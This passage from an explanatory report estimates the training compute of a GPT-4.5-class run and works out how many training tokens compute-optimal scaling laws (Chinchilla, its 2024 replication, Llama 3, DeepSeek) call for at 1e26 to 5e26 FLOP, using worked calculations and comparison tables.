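# How much text compute-optimal training needs near 10^26 FLOP, and whether enough existed in 2024–2025

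## What is being compared, and how much compute did a GPT-4.5-class run use?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train one by running a very large collection of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. Its accuracy depends mostly on how many adjustable numbers it has and how much text developers train it on. Increasing either takes more computing power. Researchers have fitted equations, called scaling laws, that relate prediction error to model size and amount of text, and developers use them to decide how to split a computing budget between the two.

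Under the scaling laws, the compute-optimal amount of training text grows with compute. By 2024 the largest training runs used so much compute that it was no longer clear whether people had written enough usable text for them. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a convenient test case. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and the company made it mainly by scaling up ordinary training on text, without the "reasoning" training that other models of the period received.

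This report compares the amount of text a GPT-4.5-class training run would ideally use with the amount a developer could have collected in 2024–2025. Estimating the first amount requires a figure for the run's compute, which OpenAI has never published.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Language models process text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens is about eight million such novels. A model's size is the count of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

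Training aims to lower the model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The model's overall loss is the average of these values over a large body of text.

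Any comparison of text supply and demand must distinguish unique tokens from training tokens. Unique tokens are the tokens in the collection, counted once. Training tokens are all the tokens the model processes during the run, including repetitions. One full pass over the collection is an epoch (not to be confused with Epoch AI, the research group whose estimates of computing budgets appear below). A developer who trains for four epochs on a collection of 10 trillion unique tokens uses 40 trillion training tokens. This takes as much compute as training on 40 trillion tokens of fresh text, but with only a quarter as much distinct material.

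### Why compute is about six times parameters times tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The compute of a training run is its total FLOP. These totals are very large, so researchers write them in powers of ten, where 1e26 means a one followed by 26 zeros.

A simple formula ties compute to the two quantities that a developer chooses:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

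Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Computing a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter and token, or 2 FLOP. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to lower the loss. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4 FLOP, because the computer must calculate how the loss depends on every layer's intermediate results as well as on every parameter.

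For a small model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 1e9 × 2e10, or 1.2e20 FLOP. A single Nvidia H100, the chip most American developers relied on in 2024, would take about three and a half days at a realistic speed of 4e14 FLOP per second.

The formula is approximate because it leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. The omitted part grows with the length of the passage but is usually a small share of the total in large models. For sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

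Under this formula, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model only by using less text. For example, dividing a budget of 3e26 FLOP by six gives 5e25 for the product of parameters and tokens, so a model with 1 trillion parameters could train on 50 trillion tokens. Doubling the model to 2 trillion parameters would cut the text to 25 trillion tokens, while halving it to 500 billion would leave enough compute for 100 trillion.

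A training run wastes compute if the model is too small or too large for the amount of text. A small model has limited capacity, so after a while each further trillion tokens lowers its loss very little. A huge model trained on little text has too few examples to set its parameters well. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens lies between these extremes and gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. The best-known estimate of it, the Chinchilla rule, is about 20 tokens per parameter.

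*Slowdown After 2028* (Vladimir Nesov, 2025) points out that it is often useful to train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. For a popular chatbot, the savings on each answer can outweigh the extra training cost. The compute-optimal figure is therefore the amount of text that makes the best use of a given training budget, not an estimate of what OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

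### Estimating the budget from chips and days

The formula gives the compute budget directly when a model's size and amount of training text are known. Meta published both for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI used them to calculate 3.8e25 FLOP in its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Outsiders have neither number for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits the model to "scaling up compute and data" and says the company trained it on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but gives no quantities. The system card that OpenAI (2025) published the same day, which describes the model's training and safety tests, gives none either.

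The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware. Compute equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed that goes into useful training, times the length of the run in seconds. The best published figures for chips and days come from Epoch AI, which needed them to estimate OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute. Epoch AI worked from these figures because it had more evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training duration than about its FLOP.

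Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and on a third party's estimate. It estimates that the run lasted 90 to 165 days, because it thinks training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Both ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles.

An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. No run reaches that speed in practice, since chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. A common assumption is that 40 percent of the rated speed, the utilisation, turns into useful work. Each chip then contributes 4e14 FLOP per second. Multiplying out the ends of Epoch AI's ranges gives the following totals:

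| | 90 days | 165 days |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s | 1.2e26 FLOP | 2.3e26 FLOP |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.1e26 FLOP | 5.7e26 FLOP |

So the estimate runs from about 1.2e26 to 5.7e26 FLOP. This is wider than a 10th-to-90th percentile range, which is what the cluster size and duration ranges are. If cluster size and duration are independent, the chance that both fall below their 10th percentiles is only one in a hundred. Treating each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and combining them gives a 10th-to-90th percentile range of roughly 1.5e26 to 4.6e26, with a midpoint near 2.7e26. The true spread from these two sources may be narrower still, because a developer with fewer chips has a reason to run them for longer.

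The 40 percent utilisation figure, by contrast, may be too high. It is an assumption, and nobody outside OpenAI has measured the real value. Llama 3.1 405B offers a rough check. Meta's run took about 31 million H100-hours, according to the trade publication R&D World. Dividing Epoch AI's figure of 3.8e25 FLOP by that time gives 3.4e14 FLOP per second for each chip, or 34 percent of the rated speed. Using 34 percent for GPT-4.5 would lower every total in the table by about 15 percent.

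GPT-4.5 seems to have been a harder run than Llama's. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of annotated notes, transcribes parts of a conversation in which OpenAI staff described the training. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, recalled that the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster", so they had to spread the run over several, and that their software was close to the limit of what it could keep running. Stoppages and slow links between sites would both reduce the average speed, which would lower the compute estimate. But the use of several clusters also means that a chip count for one site in Arizona could be too low, and correcting that would raise the estimate. There is no good way to tell which correction is larger.

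### How the figure compares with other estimates

Nesov reaches a similar result with a single set of assumptions. He assumes 100,000 H100s at 1e15 FLOP per second, 40 percent utilisation and a run of three and a half months, and estimates that GPT-4.5 and xAI's model Grok 3 each "possibly" used about 3e26 FLOP. His inputs multiply out to about 3.7e26, so he has rounded down; 3e26 corresponds to a run of just under three months. The difference matters little here. His estimate does not independently confirm the hardware calculation above, because it uses the same method, the same utilisation and a cluster at the top of Epoch AI's range.

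Grok 3 is the closest comparison, because xAI trained it at about the same time and has been more open about its hardware. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6e26 FLOP, based on training time, available chips and public statements from xAI and Musk, and labels the estimate "high-precision". The figure looks a little less certain than that. R&D World reports that Grok 3 took around 200 million GPU-hours, which would come to only 2.9e26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. Reaching 4.6e26 in the same hours would have required each chip to sustain 64 percent of its 16-bit speed, nearly double what the Llama figures imply. The reported hours may be too low, or xAI may have done some of the work in a faster number format. Epoch AI warns in its study of the later Grok 4 that xAI's public statements are often vague. Both estimates still imply that a developer could run a budget of several times 1e26 FLOP on 2024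 hardware.

Epoch AI has also published a much lower estimate for GPT-4.5. The list that gives Grok 3 as 4.6e26 FLOP puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, about half the lowest total in the table above. Epoch AI marks this estimate as "low-precision" and appears to have inferred it from the model's benchmark scores. The method fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute from another model's scores. When Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval reaching a factor of 5. If 6.4e25 is too low by the average factor, the actual figure is about 1.4e26, and an error at the edge of the interval would make it 3.2e26.

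The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, but the hardware estimate deserves much more weight. The benchmark method estimates compute from a model's performance, which requires assuming that the developer achieved typical performance for the compute used. If GPT-4.5 scored lower on standard tests than is typical for its training compute, the method will underestimate that compute.

OpenAI's own comparisons with GPT-4 also count against the low figure. In the *GPT 4.5* transcript, an OpenAI speaker says each whole number in the GPT series has meant a hundredfold increase, and Tootoonchian describes the aim for GPT-4.5 as "another 10x jump". Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP. Ten times that is 2.1e26, well within the hardware range, whereas 6.4e25 would be only a threefold increase.

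The tenfold jump may not have been all compute, however. On the day of the release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described GPT-4.5 to Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, as the next order of magnitude, but he was counting "efficiency improvements" as well as additional compute. If efficiency supplied part of the factor of ten, raw compute rose by less. The system card describes GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", which cannot be converted into a number of FLOP. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter analysis, also estimates about ten times GPT-4's compute, based on five times the parameters and twice the text, but states that no released numbers support this.

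Training cost provides another check on the compute estimate. An illustrative calculation in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses about $200 million for GPT-4.5's main training on text. At the usual rental price of around $2 per H100-hour, that buys 100 million hours, or 1.4e26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation. According to a footnote in the same article, GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million H100-hours, or 3.5e26 FLOP at the same utilisation. The two costs for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile, and the article describes its numbers as uncertain, but either would imply a compute budget within the range estimated from the hardware.

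All of these figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI spent much more on experiments, which don't add to the text that one model needs. Epoch AI estimates the company's total research and development compute for 2024 at about $5 billion. The final run also includes some later training to turn the raw model into a usable assistant, but this makes little difference. Epoch AI notes in its article on GPT-5 that until recently most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for the initial training on text as for everything that followed.

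### What lower-precision arithmetic would change

The estimates so far assume 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic as 1,979 trillion operations per second, about twice the 1,000 trillion (1e15) used above.

OpenAI seems to have taken some advantage of this. In *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement*, the software engineer U-Zyn Chua notes that the presenters in the company's launch video describe aggressive low-precision training. It is unknown how much of the arithmetic used low precision. Nesov doubles his estimate to about 6e26 FLOP if OpenAI trained in 8-bit.

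Using 8-bit arithmetic probably would not have fully doubled the compute. Developers who train in 8-bit usually keep the most sensitive steps in higher precision, and the lower precision does not speed up the network between chips, so utilisation tends to fall as the rated speed rises. Doubling the highest total in the table would give 1.1e27 FLOP, but OpenAI would have needed the largest plausible cluster, the longest plausible run and the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic to reach it. An upper end of no more than Nesov's 6e26 FLOP is more sensible.

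The change affects how much text is needed because the formula counts operations regardless of precision. If the same chips perform twice as many operations in the same time, the developer can train a larger model, use more training tokens, or do some of both. It is less clear whether an 8-bit operation improves the model as much as a 16-bit one, which is another reason for caution about the highest figures.

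### Three reference budgets

"GPT-4.5-class compute" therefore means about 1e26 to 6e26 FLOP, and 1e26, 3e26 and 5e26 can represent that range. The best single guess is 3e26, which is close to both the midpoint of the hardware calculation and Nesov's estimate. The 1e26 figure allows for a small cluster with poor utilisation. A 5e26 run would be slightly bigger than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. OpenAI could have reached that size with a large cluster and a long run, or in less time with 8-bit arithmetic.

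| Budget | Equivalent run at 4e14 FLOP per second per chip | Parameters × training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 40,000 H100s for 72 days | 1.7e25 |
| 3e26 FLOP | 100,000 H100s for 87 days | 5.0e25 |
| 5e26 FLOP | 100,000 H100s for 145 days | 8.3e25 |

The last column is the budget divided by six. Dividing that figure by the number of parameters gives the number of training tokens, and choosing a ratio of tokens to parameters determines both numbers.

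A fivefold uncertainty in the compute budget leads to a smaller uncertainty in the token count. If a developer increases model size and text in the same proportion, compute rises with the square of the text, so doubling both parameters and tokens takes four times the compute. Going from 1e26 to 5e26 FLOP then multiplies the tokens by the square root of five, or about 2.2. Even a full doubling of compute from 8-bit arithmetic would raise the amount of text by only about 40 percent.

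## How many tokens does the Chinchilla rule ask for?

The Chinchilla rule comes from a DeepMind study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). At the time, developers were building ever larger models while barely changing the amount of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. This was consistent with an earlier scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues (2020), under which a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind study found instead that the text should grow about as fast as the model.

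### The 2022 experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between parameters and text.

The training-curve method used models of fixed sizes, up to 10 billion parameters. The team trained each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run that had reached the lowest loss and recorded its size and number of tokens. They then fitted power laws, in which the best number of tokens and the best number of parameters each grow in proportion to compute raised to a fixed exponent. Both exponents were 0.50, so tokens and parameters each grow with the square root of compute.

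For the fixed-budget method, the team chose nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving each as much text as the budget allowed. Plotting loss against model size gives a U-shaped curve, since models that are too small or too large do worse. They fitted a parabola to each curve to find its minimum, then fitted power laws to the nine minima. They found that the optimal amount of text grows as compute to the power 0.51, and the optimal number of parameters as compute to the power 0.49.

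The loss-equation method fits a single equation to the final losses of all the runs, which predicts loss from any combination of parameters and tokens. Minimizing the predicted loss for a fixed compute budget gives the best split between the two. This method gave scaling exponents of 0.54 for tokens and 0.46 for parameters.

Small differences between these exponents matter over long extrapolations, although the team described the results as similar. Going from 3e21 to 1e26 FLOP multiplies compute by about 33,000, and 33,000 to the power of 0.04 is about 1.5. So if two laws agree at 3e21 FLOP but have exponents of 0.50 and 0.54, the second gives about 1.5 times as much text at 1e26 FLOP.

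The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues was much larger, and Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of it to the learning rate. This rate controls how much the model's parameters change at each step, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of training length. Their measurements partway through a run therefore understated how well a model could do on less text with a schedule matched to that length. This contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

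Hoffmann and colleagues tested their findings at a larger scale using Gopher's compute budget of 5.76e23 FLOP. Their methods suggested that the best model for that budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about one for Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

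This result is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, but weaker evidence for 20 tokens per parameter in particular. The team chose the upper end of their range of sizes partly because of the data they had and partly for computational efficiency. They did not train the 40-billion-parameter alternative, which would have used about 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter, so Chinchilla's success doesn't show which ratio is better.

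### The token counts at 20 per parameter

The rule and the compute formula, C = 6 × N × D, together determine the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the formula against a detailed count of the operations in six of their models. The two differed by at most 10 percent, and by 1 percent for the largest of the six.

Under the rule, D = 20 × N, so N = D/20. Putting this into the formula gives:

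C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 6D²/20

Rearranging gives D² = 20C/6, and so:

D = √(20C/6)

For a budget of 1e26 FLOP, 20C/6 is 3.33e26, and its square root is 1.83e13, or about 18 trillion tokens. Dividing by 20 gives a model with 0.91 trillion parameters. The three reference budgets work out as follows:

| Budget | Training tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 0.91 trillion |
| 3e26 FLOP | 32 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
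| 5e26 FLOP | 41 trillion | 2.0 trillion |

The middle figure is more than 20 times the text that Chinchilla used and about 100 times what GPT-3 used. That much text would fill about 260 million novels.

The rule also assumes that almost none of this text is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues ran their scaling experiments on less than one epoch of data, and the full Chinchilla run repeated only two parts of its dataset, Wikipedia (3.4 epochs) and a large set of web pages (1.24 epochs). The figures in the table are therefore best read as unique tokens, unless separate evidence shows that repeated text works just as well.

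For a fixed amount of compute, the token count grows with the square root of the ratio of tokens to parameters, so an error in the ratio causes a smaller percentage error in the token count. Doubling the ratio from 20 to 40 raises the token count by 41 percent, because the model shrinks at the same time. But the 2022 study's own results suggest that the ratio could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

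### The original methods disagree near 1e26 FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues published tables of the optimal compute and training text for models of various sizes. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, the training-curve method gives 21.2 trillion tokens at 1.27e26 FLOP, and the fixed-budget method gives 26.5 trillion tokens at 1.59e26 FLOP. These are about 21 and 27 tokens per parameter, both fairly close to the rule.

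The loss-equation method gives far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule. At 1.36e26 FLOP, between the two budgets above, it gives a model with only 520 billion parameters trained on 43.5 trillion tokens, or 84 tokens per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, it gives 94.1 trillion tokens, at a budget of 5.65e26 FLOP.

At exactly 1e26 FLOP, interpolating between the rows of these tables gives about 19 trillion tokens for the training-curve method, 21 trillion for the fixed-budget method and 37 trillion for the loss-equation method.

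Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the loss equation predicted smaller optimal models. They pointed out that their fitting procedure gave less weight to the runs with the least compute, and that the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at higher budgets. A method that relied more on the larger runs would therefore predict smaller models, trained on more text. This explanation was reasonable, but later work found that much of the gap had a simpler cause.

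### Finding the optimal split from the loss equation

The equation that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has the form:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because text is never perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and the text grow.

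With compute fixed, D = C/(6N). A larger model reduces the parameter term but leaves less compute for text, which increases the text term. To find the model size with the lowest loss, substitute C/(6N) for D, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. Multiplying through by N then gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the optimum, making the model 1 percent larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1 percent more text. If one of the two helped more, the developer could lower the loss further by shifting compute towards it.

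Substituting for D once more gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β. Solving for N, and then for D, yields:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The best ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the ratio is the same at every budget, so a single rule such as 20 to 1 can hold. If α is larger than β, bigger budgets need more tokens per parameter.

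The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues found, before rounding, give this equation:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Here G is about 1.30, and the exponent for text is 0.3392/0.6241, or 0.5435. At 1e26 FLOP, C/6 is 1.67e25. Raising that to the 0.5435 power and dividing by 1.30 gives 3.9e13, or 39 trillion tokens, for a model with about 420 billion parameters. This is slightly more than the 37 trillion interpolated from the published table, presumably because the constants behind the table differ slightly.

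In the equation, α is larger than β, so the ratio of tokens to parameters rises with compute, from about 59 at Chinchilla's budget to over 90 at 1e26 FLOP.

### The 2024 replication

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to reproduce this fit. The team, at Epoch AI, did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed part of it from a chart in the 2022 paper. The position of each dot on the chart gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs this way. They left out five with unusually high losses, all of which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and fitted the same equation to the other 240:

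L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

These constants change the optimal split a lot. G falls to 0.12 and the exponent for text falls to 0.487. At 1e26 FLOP, the equation gives 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 trillion parameters, or about 16 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's own budget, it gives 1.3 trillion tokens and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly what DeepMind used.

Besiroglu and colleagues identified two reasons for the difference, one of which was rounding. The body of the 2022 paper gives the text exponent as 0.28, but the unrounded value, 0.2849, appears in comments in the paper's source file. For a typical run in the experiments, rounding alone makes the text term about 13 percent too large, because the exponent applies to such large numbers. It also changes the optimal split considerably. With the rounded constants, the equation gives 50 trillion tokens at 1e26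 FLOP instead of 39 trillion.

The other reason was that the fitting software had stopped too early. This software, called an optimiser, adjusts the constants step by step until further changes barely improve the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look smaller, so the optimiser stopped before it reached the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the 2022 study, confirmed this after the replication came out.

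The original results contained a clue to the problem, because Hoffmann and colleagues reported a very narrow range for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The early stopping explains the narrow range too. The DeepMind team estimated the uncertainty by repeating the fit on random subsets of the data, and each time the optimiser barely moved from its starting point.

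At 1e26 FLOP, the faulty constants imply a need for more than twice as much text as the replication's corrected equation does. In a summary on Epoch AI's website, Besiroglu and colleagues list later work that relied on the faulty constants. The list includes some of Epoch AI's own research and a popular blog post, "chinchilla's wild implications", which used them to illustrate the idea that developers might be running out of data.

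The refit makes the loss equation agree with the other two methods again, but it is not very precise. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that, at 1e26 FLOP or more, the data are consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. For a given amount of compute, the number of training tokens grows with the square root of this ratio, so the tenfold range becomes a roughly threefold range in tokens. Restoring the five excluded runs raises their best estimate to 25.6 tokens per parameter.

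The table below compares the estimates, in trillions of tokens:

| Estimate | 1e26 FLOP | 3e26 FLOP | 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter | 18 | 32 | 41 |
| Training-curve method | 19 | 33 | 42 |
| Fixed-budget method | 21 | 37 | 48 |
| Original loss equation, unrounded | 39 | 71 | 94 |
| Refitted loss equation | 16 | 28 | 36 |
| Range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter | 8–26 | 14–45 | 18–58 |

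The original loss equation is the outlier because of a known error. The simple rule falls in the middle of the other estimates, so it is a sensible central figure. At 3e26 FLOP, however, the refit's uncertainty range runs from less than half to nearly one and a half times the rule's figure for text.

### Checks on the data and the methods

The corrected estimates agree, but they all come from the same set of training runs, so a mistake in the underlying data could affect them all. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) identifies a possible mistake in the parameter counts.

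The 2022 paper lists each model's size and design details, such as the number of layers. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the sizes from the designs with a standard formula. Their results differed from the published figures for all 50 models, by 7.4 percent on average and by up to 15.2 percent. The researchers also found that an altered formula, with a larger count for one component, matched the published sizes of 44 models.

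They then repeated the fit with each of the three sets of sizes. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter but fell slightly as compute grew. For each tenfold increase in compute, it dropped by 1.25 tokens per parameter with the published sizes, by 1.05 with the altered formula and by 0.57 with the standard one. Going from Chinchilla's budget to 1e26 FLOP takes a little over two tenfold increases, so a ratio of 20 would fall to between 17 and 19. At the low end, that reduces the text needed at 1e26 FLOP from 18 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion.

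Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately distorted the model sizes to see how large an error would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same number shifted the ratio but left it constant across budgets. Random errors mainly widened the uncertainty. Adding the same number of parameters to every model mattered more, because it changes small models proportionally much more than large ones, which changes the trend's slope. When the team added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

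If β is near its refitted value of 0.37, each tenfold increase in compute would roughly halve the ratio at the lower end of that range and raise it by more than a third at the upper end. These are extreme cases, since the smallest model had only about 42 million parameters, but they show that an error that hardly matters within the experiments can become large by 1e26 FLOP.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on the Chinchilla results. Their tests support this on the question of parameter counts, but the tests used data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, so they provide no new evidence about larger models.

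The fixed-budget method has a different weakness, which Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) described in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. Fitting parabolas can give the wrong answer even with perfect data, because the real curve of loss against model size is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the bottom of the parabola is slightly off. The error is small for the published Chinchilla equation. In simulations extended to 1e24 FLOP, the method underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3 to 5.1 percent, depending on how wide a range of model sizes it used.

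Errors can be larger when the model sizes tested at each budget are not centred on the best size. Czech and colleagues say this problem is visible in the 2022 charts. They applied the fixed-budget method to the Chinchilla data, extended it to 5.8e23 FLOP and compared the result with a direct fit of the loss equation. Judged against that fit, the method's recommended split wasted 37.9 percent of the compute, or 12.5 percent after they filtered out problematic runs. They recommend fitting the whole equation directly, which is a reason to give the refitted equation more weight than the fixed-budget figures. The same concern applies to the scaling law behind Llama 3, which Meta also estimated with parabolas.

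### How far 1e26 FLOP lies beyond the experiments

The largest budget in the fixed-budget experiments was 3e21 FLOP. A 1e26 FLOP run is about 33,000 times that, and a 5e26 FLOP run about 170,000 times. Chinchilla and Gopher used much more compute than those experiments, but 1e26 FLOP is still around 170 times their budget. They are also only two models, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had no tests at intermediate scales.

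The Chinchilla paper also reports signs that a simple power law might not hold. Separate lines fitted to the low, middle and high parts of its compute range led to different predictions, which suggested that the best models at large budgets would be even smaller than the power law implies and would therefore need more text. In the refitted loss equation, by contrast, the number of tokens per parameter falls slightly as compute grows. The experiments are too small to show which trend would dominate at 1e26 FLOP.

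The type of text adds to the uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget method on web text from C4 and computer code from GitHub, with four budgets each. The exponent for text was 0.50 on C4, close to the main result of 0.51, and 0.47 on GitHub. Extrapolated from the same amount of text at 3e21 FLOP, the code exponent would give about a third less text at 1e26 FLOP than the main exponent.

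## How far do other scaling laws move the figure?

Since 2022, other teams have remeasured the Chinchilla trend with newer text, some with larger training runs. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, their results range from about 13 trillion to 55 trillion tokens at 1e26 FLOP.

### How the data exponent changes the ratio

Most scaling studies describe the optimal number of training tokens as a power of compute:

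D = k × C^b

Here k is a constant and b is the data exponent. Since C = 6 × N × D, the optimal number of parameters scales as C^(1−b), and the ratio of tokens to parameters scales as C^(2b−1). The ratio rises with compute if b is above 0.5, stays constant if b is 0.5, and falls if b is below 0.5.

An exponent of 0.53 raises the ratio by only 15 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, but this compounds over the about four and a half tenfold increases between 3e21 FLOP, the largest budget in DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments, and 1e26 FLOP. The table below starts from a best ratio of 20 at 3e21 FLOP and shows how it changes under different exponents.

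| Data exponent | Tokens per parameter at 1e26 FLOP | Training tokens at 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 11 | 13 trillion |
| 0.50 | 20 | 18 trillion |
| 0.53 | 37 | 25 trillion |
| 0.59 | 130 | 47 trillion |

The bottom row's ratio is about 12 times the top row's, but its token count is only three and a half times as large, because the token count varies with the square root of the ratio.

Nesov compared several published exponents in an earlier essay, *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, and concluded that the best ratio of tokens to parameters at high compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200. At 1e26 FLOP, a ratio of 200 means training 290 billion parameters on 58 trillion tokens, about three times the 18 trillion that the Chinchilla rule gives.

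### Llama 3

Before choosing the size of its largest Llama 3 model, Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters at budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical report, applies DeepMind's fixed-budget method, which relies on fitted parabolas, and finds a data exponent of 0.53. At 3.8e25 FLOP, the resulting scaling law predicts that the best model has 402 billion parameters and trains on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter.

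The prediction of 16.55 trillion tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP is a better starting point for extrapolation than the report's formula, 0.29 × C^0.53. The formula gives only about 10.5 trillion tokens at that budget, because rounding the exponent changes the result a lot when C is this large. Extrapolating from the prediction avoids most of this error. A budget of 1e26 FLOP is 2.63 times as large, and 2.63^0.53 is 1.67, so the optimal amount of text rises to about 28 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 49 trillion at 3e26 FLOP and 65 trillion at 5e26, which is 50 to 60 percent more than the Chinchilla rule gives.

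There is good reason to doubt these higher figures. Czech and colleagues, who criticised the parabola method, read the individual results off Meta's chart and refitted them. With parabolas they got an exponent of 0.537, close to Meta's, which would raise the totals above by less than 2 percent. But when they fitted the whole loss equation to the same runs, they found the parabola method had overestimated the best number of tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP by about 60 percent.

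Dividing 16.55 trillion by 1.6 gives roughly 10 trillion tokens for a model with about 610 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter. The exponents α and β in the refitted equation are also nearly equal, which implies a data exponent of about 0.51. Extrapolating with that exponent gives 17 trillion tokens at 1e26 FLOP, 30 trillion at 3e26 and 38 trillion at 5e26, all slightly below the Chinchilla rule's figures.

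The lower figures seem more reliable. Czech and colleagues filtered out the runs most likely to distort the parabola method's results, mainly those at budgets where the tested model sizes were off-centre or the curve was too shallow. The two methods then gave almost the same answer. The refit still relies on data from a chart and on the Chinchilla form of the loss equation. Meta's finished model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, followed the original prediction closely, so it doesn't show whether a larger model with less text would have done better.

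Meta noticed that the curve of loss against model size flattens around its minimum as compute grows. This makes the best split between model size and tokens harder to locate, but an error in the split also raises the loss less. Czech and colleagues estimate that using 60 percent too many tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP would waste only 6.5 percent of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

### DeepSeek and Imbue

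DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found the opposite trend. Nesov gives its data exponent as 0.47, from experiments of up to 3e20 FLOP, and calculates that the best ratio would fall from about 20 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP to 12 at 4e25. Extending this trend to 1e26 FLOP gives a ratio of 11 and about 13 trillion tokens, rising to 22 trillion tokens at 3e26 FLOP and 28 trillion at 5e26.

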